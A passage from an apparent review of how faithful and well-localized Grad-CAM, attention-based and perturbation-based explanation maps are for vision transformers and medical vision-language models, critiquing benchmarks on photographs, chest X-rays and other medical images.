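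The box test is easy to pass because the boxes covered 59 percent of the image on average. Even a perfect score means only that the brightest point was always somewhere in a large area, usually near the centre. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure for six of the methods, the share of the map's total brightness inside the exact outline. Outlines covered 18 percent of the image on average.

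On this measure, no method scored above 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM's score on Swin fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51, so about half of the map's brightness lay off the object. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent lead came largely from the boxes. Their conclusion is fair for the eight networks together, but on the ViT-B/16 Grad-CAM still led the next-best method by 0.56 to 0.44. They did not apply the measure to rollout or AttnLRP, so their comparison of gradients with attention still depends on the boxes.

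Scores based on object outlines can still reward a map for highlighting the centre of the image. *HiLRP*, a September 2026 paper by largely the same researchers, added a control that uses the same blurred central spot for every image. On ImageNet photographs, this spot beat every real method on average precision and overlap with the object. Chefer and colleagues used similar measures on similar photographs, so centred objects may have inflated some of their outline scores too. A random map can't reveal this weakness, so a localization test should include a centre spot as well.

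The benchmark leaves out both Transformer Attribution and Transformer-MM, so it can't show whether gradient-weighted attention is better than gradients or attention alone. *HiLRP* partly fills this gap by testing "attention-grad", which appears to be a simple version of gradient-weighted attention. On a ViT-Base, the brightest point of the attention-grad map fell inside the box for 74% of the photographs, compared with 64% for rollout. On DeiT-Base, the figures were 86% and 48%. *HiLRP* reports using only 100 photographs for these tests, so the difference on the ViT-Base could be due to chance, but the one on DeiT-Base is too large for that. Grad-CAM scored higher than both methods on both networks.

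### A faithfulness test that measured noise

Nishankar and colleagues also tested faithfulness, mainly with a measure called faithfulness correlation. To compute it, they repeatedly altered random sets of pixels and checked whether the model's output changed more for sets with higher total scores on the map. The average correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference among the 11 methods that work on every network (*p* = 0.57).

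*HiLRP* explains such results by saying that modern transformers are so robust that masking an important region barely changes the prediction. But the correlations were just as close to zero on the ResNet-50, which isn't a transformer.

The settings offer a simpler explanation. Each set contained 224 pixels, which is less than half a percent of the image and fewer than the 256 pixels in a single patch. Altering so few scattered pixels would barely affect most networks. The software also used only 20 sets per image. For 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of about

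$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{20-1}} \approx 0.23$$

The reported standard deviation across images was 0.22 to 0.25, almost exactly what chance would produce, so the result is not evidence for or against the maps' faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and suggest trying others. The obvious first step would be to test larger sets, such as whole patches, and many more of them.

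### How rankings change with the network

The best method on one network may be a poor one on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the box test on each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation between the ResNet-50 and the larger of two EfficientViT networks was only 0.17.

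EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less computation. Grad-CAM performed poorly on it, scoring 0.70 on the smaller network and 0.55 on the larger one, where a random point would have scored higher. On the stricter outline measure, it scored 0.27 on the larger network, not far above the random level of 0.18.

The researchers' two papers explain this failure differently. *HiLRP* says linear attention leaves no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use. But in the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues checked and found the usual 7 by 7 grid of features. They suggest instead that every position in the grid draws on the whole image, which makes the features too uniform to locate anything. In 20 photographs, the features varied about half as much across the grid as Swin's did. Uniform features may well be the problem, but drawing on the whole image can't be enough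 to cause the failure, because every patch in a ViT-B/16 does that too and Grad-CAM did well there.

Methods that only alter the image and record the output work on any network, but they are slow. RISE took 0.67 seconds per image, LIME took 1.5, and occlusion, which slides a grey square across the image, took 11. Grad-CAM took 0.03 seconds. None of the slower methods beat Grad-CAM on the ViT-B/16, where LIME came closest with 0.87 on the box test. But on the larger EfficientViT, LIME scored 0.90 and occlusion 0.88, so a developer with an unusual network may find the extra time worthwhile.

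### Why the comparisons disagree about Grad-CAM

Chefer and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found Grad-CAM worse than plain attention, while Nishankar and colleagues found it among the best methods for locating objects. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers adapt the method, lists several sources for the features: patch tokens, attention matrices, attention outputs, feed-forward layers and residual connections. The first two groups used attention weights, whereas Nishankar and colleagues used patch tokens in the ViT-B/16.

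The tests also differed, since SaCo measures faithfulness and the box test measures localization, but this can't be the whole explanation. Chefer and colleagues also measured localization, and Grad-CAM still scored lower than last-layer attention, 40.8 to 46.4. The leniency of the boxes doesn't explain the difference either, because Grad-CAM also came first on the ViT-B/16 when Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines. The choice of features is therefore the most likely cause for this type of network. Running both versions on the same network with the same test would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

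On other networks, Grad-CAM's performance also depends on the architecture. Swin and PVT-v2 apply simple pooling to their final grid of features before classification, much as convolutional networks do, so they are closer to the setting Grad-CAM was designed for. *HiLRP* compared maps of these networks with estimated Shapley values for parts of the image. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with those values was 0.52 on Swin and 0.45 on PVT-v2, compared with 0.19 and 0.28 for integrated gradients. On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.08, while integrated gradients stayed at 0.28. The sample was only 50 photographs, but these gaps are larger than the margin of error, and they suggest that Grad-CAM does more on Swin and PVT-v2 than find centred objects.

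The choice of layer may also explain a comparison that strongly favours attention. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested ViT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, on WM-811K, a collection of defect maps of silicon wafers. In a deletion test, where lower scores are better, rollout scored 0.221, Grad-CAM 0.492 and a random map 0.480. Last-layer attention fell between rollout and Grad-CAM. The paper treats the result as a mismatch between Grad-CAM and transformers.

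But it applied Grad-CAM to the last transformer layer. If the software used that layer's output and the classifier read only the class token, the map would be blank and the order of removal arbitrary, so the score would be close to random. Checking the map for nonzero values would show whether this happened. Either way, rollout's score was less than half that of the random map, so on these wafers attention alone did identify regions that the network relied on.

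## What comparisons have found on medical images

In medical studies, attention maps often highlight the region an expert marked about as well as gradient-weighted attention does. Fewer studies test faithfulness, and several of those compare gradient methods only with one another, so they don't show how faithful attention alone is. Grad-CAM ranks first in some medical comparisons and last in others, as it does on photographs.

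### Benchmarks built on radiologists' marks

Researchers first ran such tests on convolutional networks. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight gradient-based methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel's brightness in the saliency map as a prediction that it belonged to the marked area, then computed the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

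| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the marks on other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is for one fixed map that does not depend on the X-ray or the classifier. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, beat it significantly on both collections. Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating disease.

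XRAI then failed a randomization test. After Arun and colleagues replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than the maps of two different X-rays resemble each other. Grad-CAM passed this test, but it located collapsed lungs no better than the fixed map did.

CheXlocalize, a benchmark that Saporta and colleagues published in 2022, added a comparison with radiologists. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes it as a set of chest X-rays from Stanford on which two board-certified radiologists outlined ten findings. Other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding. Their point counts as a hit if it falls inside the outline, as does the brightest point of a heatmap.

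Chapagai and colleagues used 520 of these findings to test Grad-CAM on their own classifiers. The radiologists hit the outline 88.8 percent of the time, while Grad-CAM hit it 57.5 percent of the time on a convolutional network and 38.1 percent on the ViT-B/16.

The transformer's low score may be due more to Grad-CAM than to the transformer. Grad-CAM's maps for the transformer were spread almost evenly over the X-ray, inside and outside the chest. Their estimates of how much of the evidence lay in the chest correlated poorly with those from LIME and SHAP (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.22), while the LIME and SHAP estimates correlated fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62). The hit rate should have been higher when the classifier reported a finding, because the network had presumably found some evidence. It rose from 54 to 69 percent on the convolutional network but fell from 37 to 15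 percent on the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues did not test attention maps or gradient-weighted attention, so their result doesn't show whether either would have done better.

### Attention and gradients on four kinds of image

The broadest medical comparison that includes plain attention is by Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*. They trained ViT-B/16 classifiers to find polyps in the colon, tumours on breast MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities on bone X-rays. For each task they started from four sets of weights: random, pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, pretrained with DINO, and pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

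Medical experts then drew boxes around the disease on 50 images per task. Chung and colleagues compared last-layer attention, Transformer Attribution and Grad-CAM, which they applied to the final self-attention layer as Chefer and colleagues had. In the pointing game, they counted how often the map's brightest point fell inside the expert's box. To measure overlap, they drew the tightest box around the brightest 5 percent of the map, then divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered.

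These are five of the 16 combinations, with Transformer Attribution shortened to TA:

| Images and starting weights | Pointing: Grad-CAM | Pointing: attention | Pointing: TA | Overlap: Grad-CAM | Overlap: attention | Overlap: TA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, labelled photographs | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Polyps, MAE | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Breast MRI, DINO | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
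| Oesophagus, random | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Bones, labelled photographs | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Attention alone had the highest pointing game score in 10 of the 16 combinations, and it tied with Transformer Attribution for the highest in two. In six of the 10 wins, it led by three images or fewer out of 50, a margin of at most 0.06.

The overlap results are more consistent. Transformer Attribution scored highest in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the three exceptions were all networks that started from random weights. In the 12 pretrained networks, Transformer Attribution always ranked first, attention second, and Grad-CAM third. The pretrained results are more useful because developers almost always start from a pretrained network.

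A few stray specks could explain why attention does better on the pointing game than on box overlap. Suppose a polyp's box covers a tenth of the image and the map highlights it perfectly, except for a small bright speck in the opposite corner. The brightest point is still on the polyp, so the map scores a hit in the pointing game. But the tightest box around the highlighted areas now covers most of the image, and the overlap drops to little more than 0.1. Attention maps are prone to such specks, as the work on registers showed, though Chung and colleagues did not check for them.

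On breast MRI, no method's overlap exceeded 0.08 with any starting weights. The scores may be low partly because of how overlap is measured. The box around the brightest 5 percent of the map must cover at least 5 percent of the image, so if a tumour's box covers only 1 percent, even an ideal map can't score above 0.2. The pointing game doesn't have this limit, but even its best score, 0.52 for attention with DINO, means that the brightest spot missed the tumour about half the time.

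Networks of nearly equal accuracy also produced very different maps. On polyps, the network pretrained on labelled photographs was 99.7 percent accurate, and its attention pointed to the polyp in 36 percent of images. The network pretrained with MAE was 99.6 percent accurate, but its attention pointed to the polyp in 96 percent. Either the two networks relied on different evidence or one network's attention was a worse guide to the evidence it used, and comparing the maps with expert boxes can't show which.

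Chung and colleagues suggest using attention maps to find the single most important location and Transformer Attribution for everything else. They also advise against using bounding boxes in future tests, because boxes around bones and the oesophagus include a lot of healthy tissue, which inflates every method's score.

Some measures of agreement are worse than comparing maps with boxes. Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), in *Is our attention misplaced?*, report that a transformer's rollout maps agreed with radiologists' marks on 94.7 percent of pixels in chest X-rays, compared with 88.1 percent for a convolutional network's occlusion maps. They counted a pixel as agreement when both the map and the radiologist left it unmarked, so a blank map would agree perfectly on every healthy patient and almost perfectly on a patient with a small nodule. The comparison also changed both the network and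 the mapping method, so the difference can't be credited to attention.

### Outlines instead of boxes

*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, November 2026) avoided several of these problems. It used the CheXlocalize outlines, gave every method the same area to highlight on each X-ray, and included a box in the centre of the image as a control. The classifier, a ViT-B/16 that other researchers had pretrained as a masked autoencoder on chest X-rays, detected fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and fluid within them (oedema).

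| Map | Overlap, effusion (87 X-rays) | Overlap, oedema (58 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.251 | 0.322 |
| Transformer-MM | 0.210 | 0.347 |
| LeGrad | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.188 |
| AttnLRP | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Centred box | 0.085 | 0.235 |

LeGrad uses the gradients with respect to the attention weights without multiplying them by the weights. It came close to Transformer-MM, which does multiply them, on both findings, so the weights added little to the gradients in this test. The comparison did not include a map made from attention alone.

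The effusion scores are better than they look, because the highlighted area covered about 28 percent of the image and the average outline about 11 percent. Even a map that contained the whole outline would score only about 0.4. On oedema, which often fills much of both lungs, the centred box scored higher than two of the methods. Tredowicz and colleagues caution that those two low scores are weak evidence about the methods themselves. Their AttnLRP maps accounted for only 48 percent of the effusion logit and 17 percent of the oedema logit, and integrated gradients failed the completeness check by a wide margin.

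Grad-CAM probably did well because this classifier reads the average of the final patch tokens instead of a class token, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Averaging does lose information in Chapagai and colleagues' classifier, which reads a class token.

### Faithfulness tests on medical classifiers

Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, compared attention rollout, Transformer Attribution and LIME on a transformer that classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy. They measured faithfulness correlation, which produced only noise in Nishankar and colleagues' tests on photographs. The average over 300 X-rays was 0.16 for Transformer Attribution, 0.10 for rollout and 0.07 for LIME.

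Rollout's 0.10 is probably worth less than it seems. A class-agnostic map may correlate negatively with the score for the predicted class and still be faithful to another class, so Komorowski and colleagues took the absolute value of rollout's correlation on each image. Absolute values can't cancel out. If the true correlations were pure noise around zero with standard deviation σ, then

$$\text{mean of } |r| \approx 0.8\,\sigma, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } |r| \approx 0.6\,\sigma$$

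With σ at 0.125, that gives a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the same figures reported for rollout. Rollout's result is therefore consistent with a map unrelated to the prediction. Transformer Attribution kept its signs, and its average is clearly above zero, given a standard deviation of 0.18 over 300 images. The average was 0.22 for healthy X-rays and 0.20 for other pneumonia, but only 0.07 for COVID-19.

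Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, compared Transformer-MM with Grad-CAM on a transformer that detected collapsed lungs. They replaced patches with patches from an X-ray that the network had classified as showing no collapsed lung, which looks more natural than black squares. On the collection with outlines, replacing the highest-scoring patches first gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.04 for Transformer-MM and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Replacing the lowest-scoring patches first gave 0.67 and 0.37, where higher is better. Both methods explain a chosen class, so neither has the advantage that class-specific maps have in many comparisons with plain attention. Wollek and colleagues attribute the gap to Grad-CAM's use of a single layer.

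Three radiologists also rated the maps. They found 47 percent of the Transformer-MM maps and 39 percent of the Grad-CAM maps useful. When the classifier had correctly found a collapsed lung, they rated the two methods about equally useful (47 and 46 of 90 ratings). Most of the difference came from X-rays that the classifier had got wrong, where they rated Transformer-MM useful 41 times out of 90 and Grad-CAM 27 times. Transformer-MM may have exposed those mistakes, or it may have made them look reasonable.

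The effect on diagnosis was very small. With Transformer-MM, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 61 to 64 percent, or three more correct readings out of 135. Each radiologist had just read the same X-ray without the map, so the second look could explain the gain. Even artificial maps drawn from the expert outlines were rated "useful" in only 63 percent of correctly detected cases.

Sula's version of Transformer-MM with learned features was significantly more faithful than the original on all three measures for one dataset, and on two of the three measures for each of the other two datasets.

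Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, reached the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM. They compared it with gradient attention rollout on blood cell and breast ultrasound images, using four pretrained networks. Grad-CAM on the DINO network gave the best scores. On blood cells, its deletion score was 0.27 (lower is better) and its insertion score was 0.75 (higher is better), compared with 0.36 and 0.45 for gradient attention rollout on the same network.

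In Barekatain and Glocker's tables, Grad-CAM won 10 of the 16 comparisons with rollout, rollout won five, and one was a tie. These results are more mixed than their statement that Grad-CAM "consistently outperforms" rollout. On both kinds of image, rollout had the better deletion score for the standard ViT and for Swin, and the gap for Swin on blood cells was large (0.60 against 0.82).

Their finding that DINO is the easiest network to explain is also uncertain. The standard ViT was a Base model, DINO a Small one, and the other two Tiny, so the networks differed in size as well as pretraining. Networks also differ in how quickly they lose confidence when any part of an image is removed. Testing a random map for each network would have shown how much of DINO's advantage came from this difference.

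*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compares Grad-CAM with attention rollout on a network that outlines diabetic foot ulcers and has six transformer layers between convolutional ones. Which method did better depended on the measure. On 200 photographs, 87 percent of Grad-CAM's brightness fell inside the wound, compared with 10 percent of rollout's. Grad-CAM also scored higher on the pointing game (0.96 to 0.87). Rollout scored higher on a thresholded overlap measure, but both scores were close to zero (0.053 for rollout and 0.011 for Grad-CAM).

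To measure faithfulness, Asare and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score and got −0.069 for rollout and −0.116 for Grad-CAM. They conclude that rollout is significantly more faithful (*p* = 0.038). But a good map should have a positive score, because the network should do better when the map's brightest pixels are restored than when they are removed. A random order should score about zero if both tests fill the gaps in the same way. Rollout therefore did less badly than Grad-CAM, but neither map looks better than chance here. The network also outlined ulcers just as well when trained without its transformer layers, so it is unclear how much the layers that rollout describes matter to the task.

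### Why the studies disagree about Grad-CAM

| Study | Images | Test | Best map | Attention alone included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Four kinds | Brightest point in box | Attention, 10 of 16 | Yes |
| Chung and colleagues | Four kinds | Overlap with box | Transformer Attribution, 13 of 16 | Yes |
| Tredowicz and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Overlap with outline | Grad-CAM or Transformer-MM | No |
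| Asare and colleagues | Foot ulcers | Brightness inside wound | Grad-CAM | Yes |
| Asare and colleagues | Foot ulcers | Insertion minus deletion | Rollout, slightly | Yes |
| Komorowski and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Faithfulness correlation | Transformer Attribution | Yes |
| Wollek and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Patch removal | Transformer-MM | No |
| Barekatain and Glocker | Blood cells, breast ultrasound | Deletion and insertion | Grad-CAM, 10 of 16 | No |

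The results conflict partly because the name Grad-CAM is used for two different calculations. Chung and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the attention layer, and it did worse than other methods. Tredowicz and colleagues applied it to the final patch tokens of a network that pools those tokens, and it did well.

But the choice of calculation can't explain all the differences in results. Chapagai and colleagues took Grad-CAM from the patch tokens entering the last attention layer, as Nishankar and colleagues did when Grad-CAM came first on photographs, but it did badly on X-rays. The photographs had large objects near the centre, while many signs of lung disease are small and off to one side, so Grad-CAM may have done well on the photographs because the objects were easy to locate. Differences in the two networks' training may also have contributed.

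The results also depend on the measure used, as with the foot ulcers, and on pretraining. In Chung and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM's hit rate on bone X-rays was 0.30 with MAE weights and 0.78 with DINO weights. This fits Barekatain and Glocker's preference for DINO, but on oesophagus images Grad-CAM did best with the network that started from random weights.

Transformer Attribution and Transformer-MM have performed more consistently. Five studies in the table tested at least one of them or a gradient-weighted rollout, and one of the two methods ranked first or tied for first in all but Barekatain and Glocker's. Gradient attention rollout also tied for best in the breast MRI study of removal methods. For a standard ViT with a class token, gradient-weighted attention is therefore a safer first choice than Grad-CAM.

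### Why overlap with a lesion cannot settle faithfulness

Wollek and colleagues found a real case of the chest-drain shortcut. On some X-rays, both Transformer-MM and Grad-CAM highlighted a chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. The radiologists later said the maps helped them see this weakness, yet those maps would have close to zero overlap with the outlined disease.

Overlap also depends on the quality of both the map and the network. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network averages its final features before classifying, so the values in its Grad-CAM map, before the negative ones are dropped, add up exactly to the class score apart from a constant. The map is therefore a highly faithful account of the network's last step, but its brightest point still missed the radiologists' outline 42 percent of the time. Some of those misses probably mean that the network used the wrong evidence,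 which a developer would want to know.

A prediction can be wrong even when its map highlights the right place. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct positive findings from false alarms. At the training hospital, the area under the curve was 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier's confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. At two hospitals in Vietnam, the convolutional network's correct findings tended to have more concentrated maps, but a rule fitted at the training hospital reflected a slight tendency in the opposite direction and made error detection worse.

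Developers can still use expert outlines to test faithfulness by masking the outlined lesion and checking whether the class score falls. If it falls, the network relied on the lesion, and a faithful map should highlight it. If the map highlights the lesion but the score barely changes, there is reason to doubt the map.

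## Where both kinds of map fail in medical vision-language models

A medical vision-language model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about an X-ray or writes the report instead of giving each disease a score. Researchers have also applied attention maps and gradient maps to these models, but two studies from 2026 found that neither reliably shows which part of the X-ray determined the answer.

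### From a class score to a sentence

In MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google, the encoder turns an X-ray into 256 image tokens, arranged in a 16 by 16 grid. A 34-layer language model takes these tokens together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time, computing each from the image, the question and the answer so far. MedGemma has no class token, so developers usually make an attention map from the weights that connect the last text token to the image tokens. They have to choose among many layers and heads, and some of the attention goes to the text instead of the image.

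A gradient map needs a target. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" works much like a class score. For a longer answer *y*, the target can be a single word or the log-probability of the whole sequence, given the image *I* and question *q*:

$$\log p(y \mid I, q) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

A gradient map can be computed for a single word or for the whole generated sequence, and both choices have drawbacks. Once a model has written "small left pleural", the word "effusion" is nearly certain whatever the X-ray shows. A gradient map for "effusion" would be almost empty, even though the image determined the earlier words. A map for the whole sequence would cover those words, but also every article and comma.

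Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe a photograph in which an officer's cap was important evidence. Attribution straight from the answer to the image ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches. When they also counted influence that passed through intermediate words such as "badge", the cap ranked second. Long medical reports may have the same problem. In an experiment by Cheng and Subramanian, cited in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), replacing the X-ray with a blank image mattered less as the model received more of the preceding report.

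### Whether the image affects the answer at all

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One of them, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" every time. A text-only MedGemma model, which received no X-ray, was right 55.3 percent of the time and beat two of the five models that did. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8 percent because it nearly always said "yes". Four systems did use the image, but they still kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis.

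Larger models have shown similar behaviour. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy. They often described details of images they had not been given.

An attention map can show bright spots even when the model's answer doesn't depend on the image, because the image tokens always receive some attention. Developers therefore need to check whether changing the image changes the answer before they interpret a map. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares models' answers when they are given the real image, a blank image, an image with shuffled pixels, a similar image from another case, and no image.

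### Hiding one patch at a time

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heatmaps against the effect of hiding parts of the X-ray. They covered each of the X-ray's 256 patches with grey, one at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. The resulting causal map takes 256 runs per X-ray. A patch has a positive value if hiding it weakens this preference and a negative value if hiding it strengthens it.

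The attention map was the average of the attention weights over all heads in layers 10 to 20. On 474 X-rays from the PadChest collection, its rank correlation with the causal map was −0.098 for the base MedGemma. The correlation was −0.050 and −0.168 for two versions fine-tuned on a small set of questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, it was −0.117 on a coarser grid.

They then compared six kinds of map with the absolute causal map, which keeps the size of each effect but drops its sign. These are the correlations for the base MedGemma:

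| Map | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 |
| Gradient × attention | −0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 |
| Winsor-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | −0.059 |
| RISE | +0.010 |

Adding gradients made almost no difference. RISE scored near zero because random masking barely changed the model's output, which made the RISE maps almost uniform.

The negative signs matter less than the lack of any positive relation. A rank correlation of −0.098 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in the ranks. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlation for raw attention was slightly positive (0.05 to 0.06) for the three MedGemma versions. Attention therefore gives little information about which patches matter, but it doesn't consistently highlight the wrong ones.

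Dropping the signs of the causal effects may also have been unfair to the gradient methods. Suppose three patches have effects of −3, −2 and −1. A perfectly accurate signed gradient map would rank the third patch highest, while the absolute causal map would rank the first highest, giving a correlation of −1. This can't explain the result for raw attention, which has no signs, but it could have lowered the scores for integrated gradients and gradient times attention if those maps kept their signs.

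Hiding single patches can also understate how much a model relies on a finding. An enlarged heart spans dozens of patches, so covering one leaves the evidence almost intact. A small effect from hiding even a whole region doesn't prove that the model ignored it. When Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's whole box, their image-only classifier changed only 6.3 percent of its correct answers, compared with 33.5 percent for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Yet when they swapped X-rays, the classifier responded to the diagnosis more reliably than any of the language models.

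The grey colour is a lesser concern, because Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and none produced a positive correlation. Their causal map also had 14.8 percent of its mass inside the radiologists' boxes, compared with 8.7 percent for the attention map, so the causal map seems to contain more than noise.

### What the two controls establish

The audit also compared the maps with radiologists' outlines from CheXlocalize. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22 percent of its brightness inside the outlines. Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM to check that the test could identify maps that do locate disease. Both classifiers' maps did significantly better than shuffled maps on every outline measure.

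But one of these controls put only 20.9 percent of its brightness inside the outlines, while the best MedGemma map reached 21.4 percent, so a score below 22 percent is not in itself a sign of failure. The controls do show that the outline measures can detect localization. However, Sadanandan and Behzadan report no correlation between the controls' heatmaps and patch-by-patch causal maps, so they have no example of a good heatmap passing their most important test.

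LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, was the exception among the vision-language models, with a correlation of +0.137. This doesn't make its attention map trustworthy, because 99.1 percent of its answers matched those it gave from the text alone. The image therefore had little influence for a map to explain. A high correlation is useful only if hiding parts of the image changes the answer substantially.

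A model can also rely on the right region without having a usable attention map. The software for CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist, doesn't expose the relevant attention weights, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. The results differed between two hospital collections. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box had a much larger effect, by 0.57 with grey filling and 0.69 with blurring. On PadChest, the difference was 0.04, and its confidence interval included zero.

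### Editing the finding out of the X-ray

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, replaced grey patches with realistic edits. They started from X-rays with expert boxes around abnormalities and asked six models whether each finding was present. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
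2. Its answer flipped after RadEdit, an image generator for X-rays, removed the finding from the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when RadEdit altered everything outside the box.

For the remaining questions, the boxed region was necessary to the answer, so a good map should highlight it. This is a stronger basis for judging maps than the boxes alone, which show only what an expert considers relevant. The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 1,880 samples with direct answers and 2,060 in which the model reasons step by step before answering.

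The filter removed most questions, leaving only 1.4 to 20.3 percent depending on the model and collection. On the ImaGenome collection, Gemma3-4B answered 85 percent correctly, but only 3 percent passed all three checks. The correct answer was always "yes", so a bias toward "yes" could explain much of that accuracy. The filter may also have removed some valid cases because of imperfect edits.

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods. They converted each heatmap into boxes and measured overlap with the expert boxes, precision (how much of the predicted area was correct) and recall (how much of the expert area it covered). These are some of the results for direct answers, in percent:

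| Method | ImaGenome overlap | Precision | Recall | VinDr-CXR overlap | PadChest-GR overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attention head | 15.9 | 48.2 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
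| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Apart from MedFocus, the paper's own method, gradient-weighted attention seems to perform best on ImaGenome, but its recall is almost perfect and its overlap nearly equals its precision. A box around the whole X-ray would produce the same pattern. On VinDr-CXR, its recall was 100 percent and its overlap and precision were both 7.73 percent. The other ten existing methods scored lower than gradient-weighted attention on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, so outlining the entire image could have beaten them there.

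The conversion into boxes may have caused this failure. Xiong and colleagues kept the brightest pixels, grouped those that touched, and drew a rectangle around each group. A thin bright line between opposite corners of an X-ray would become a box around the whole image. The test therefore shows that these boxes are useless for finding the evidence, but it provides much less information about the heatmap before conversion.

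Xiong and colleagues checked part of this objection by tuning the brightness threshold for three methods on separate questions. Average overlap rose from 14.0 to 25.3 percent for the attention head, from 13.2 to 26.4 percent for integrated gradients, and from 20.4 to 25.8 percent for occlusion. Integrated gradients went from worst to best of the three, so rankings at a fixed threshold are unreliable. But even after tuning, the three methods only matched gradient-weighted attention, which has a sample-weighted average of 26.3 percent and effectively draws a box around the whole image.

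### Masking named anatomy

MedFocus avoids pixel-level heatmaps. It locates 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the patient's X-ray to a normal one with known regions. It then blacks out a rectangle around each region and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer falls:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\!\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid \text{original}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{region } c \text{ masked})\big)$$

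Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier words of the answer. MedFocus also tries some pairs of regions, such as both lungs, and reports the region or pair with the largest drop. If no region matters enough, it returns the whole image. The procedure took 1.65 seconds per X-ray, compared with 0.60 for gradient-weighted attention and 7.6 for integrated gradients.

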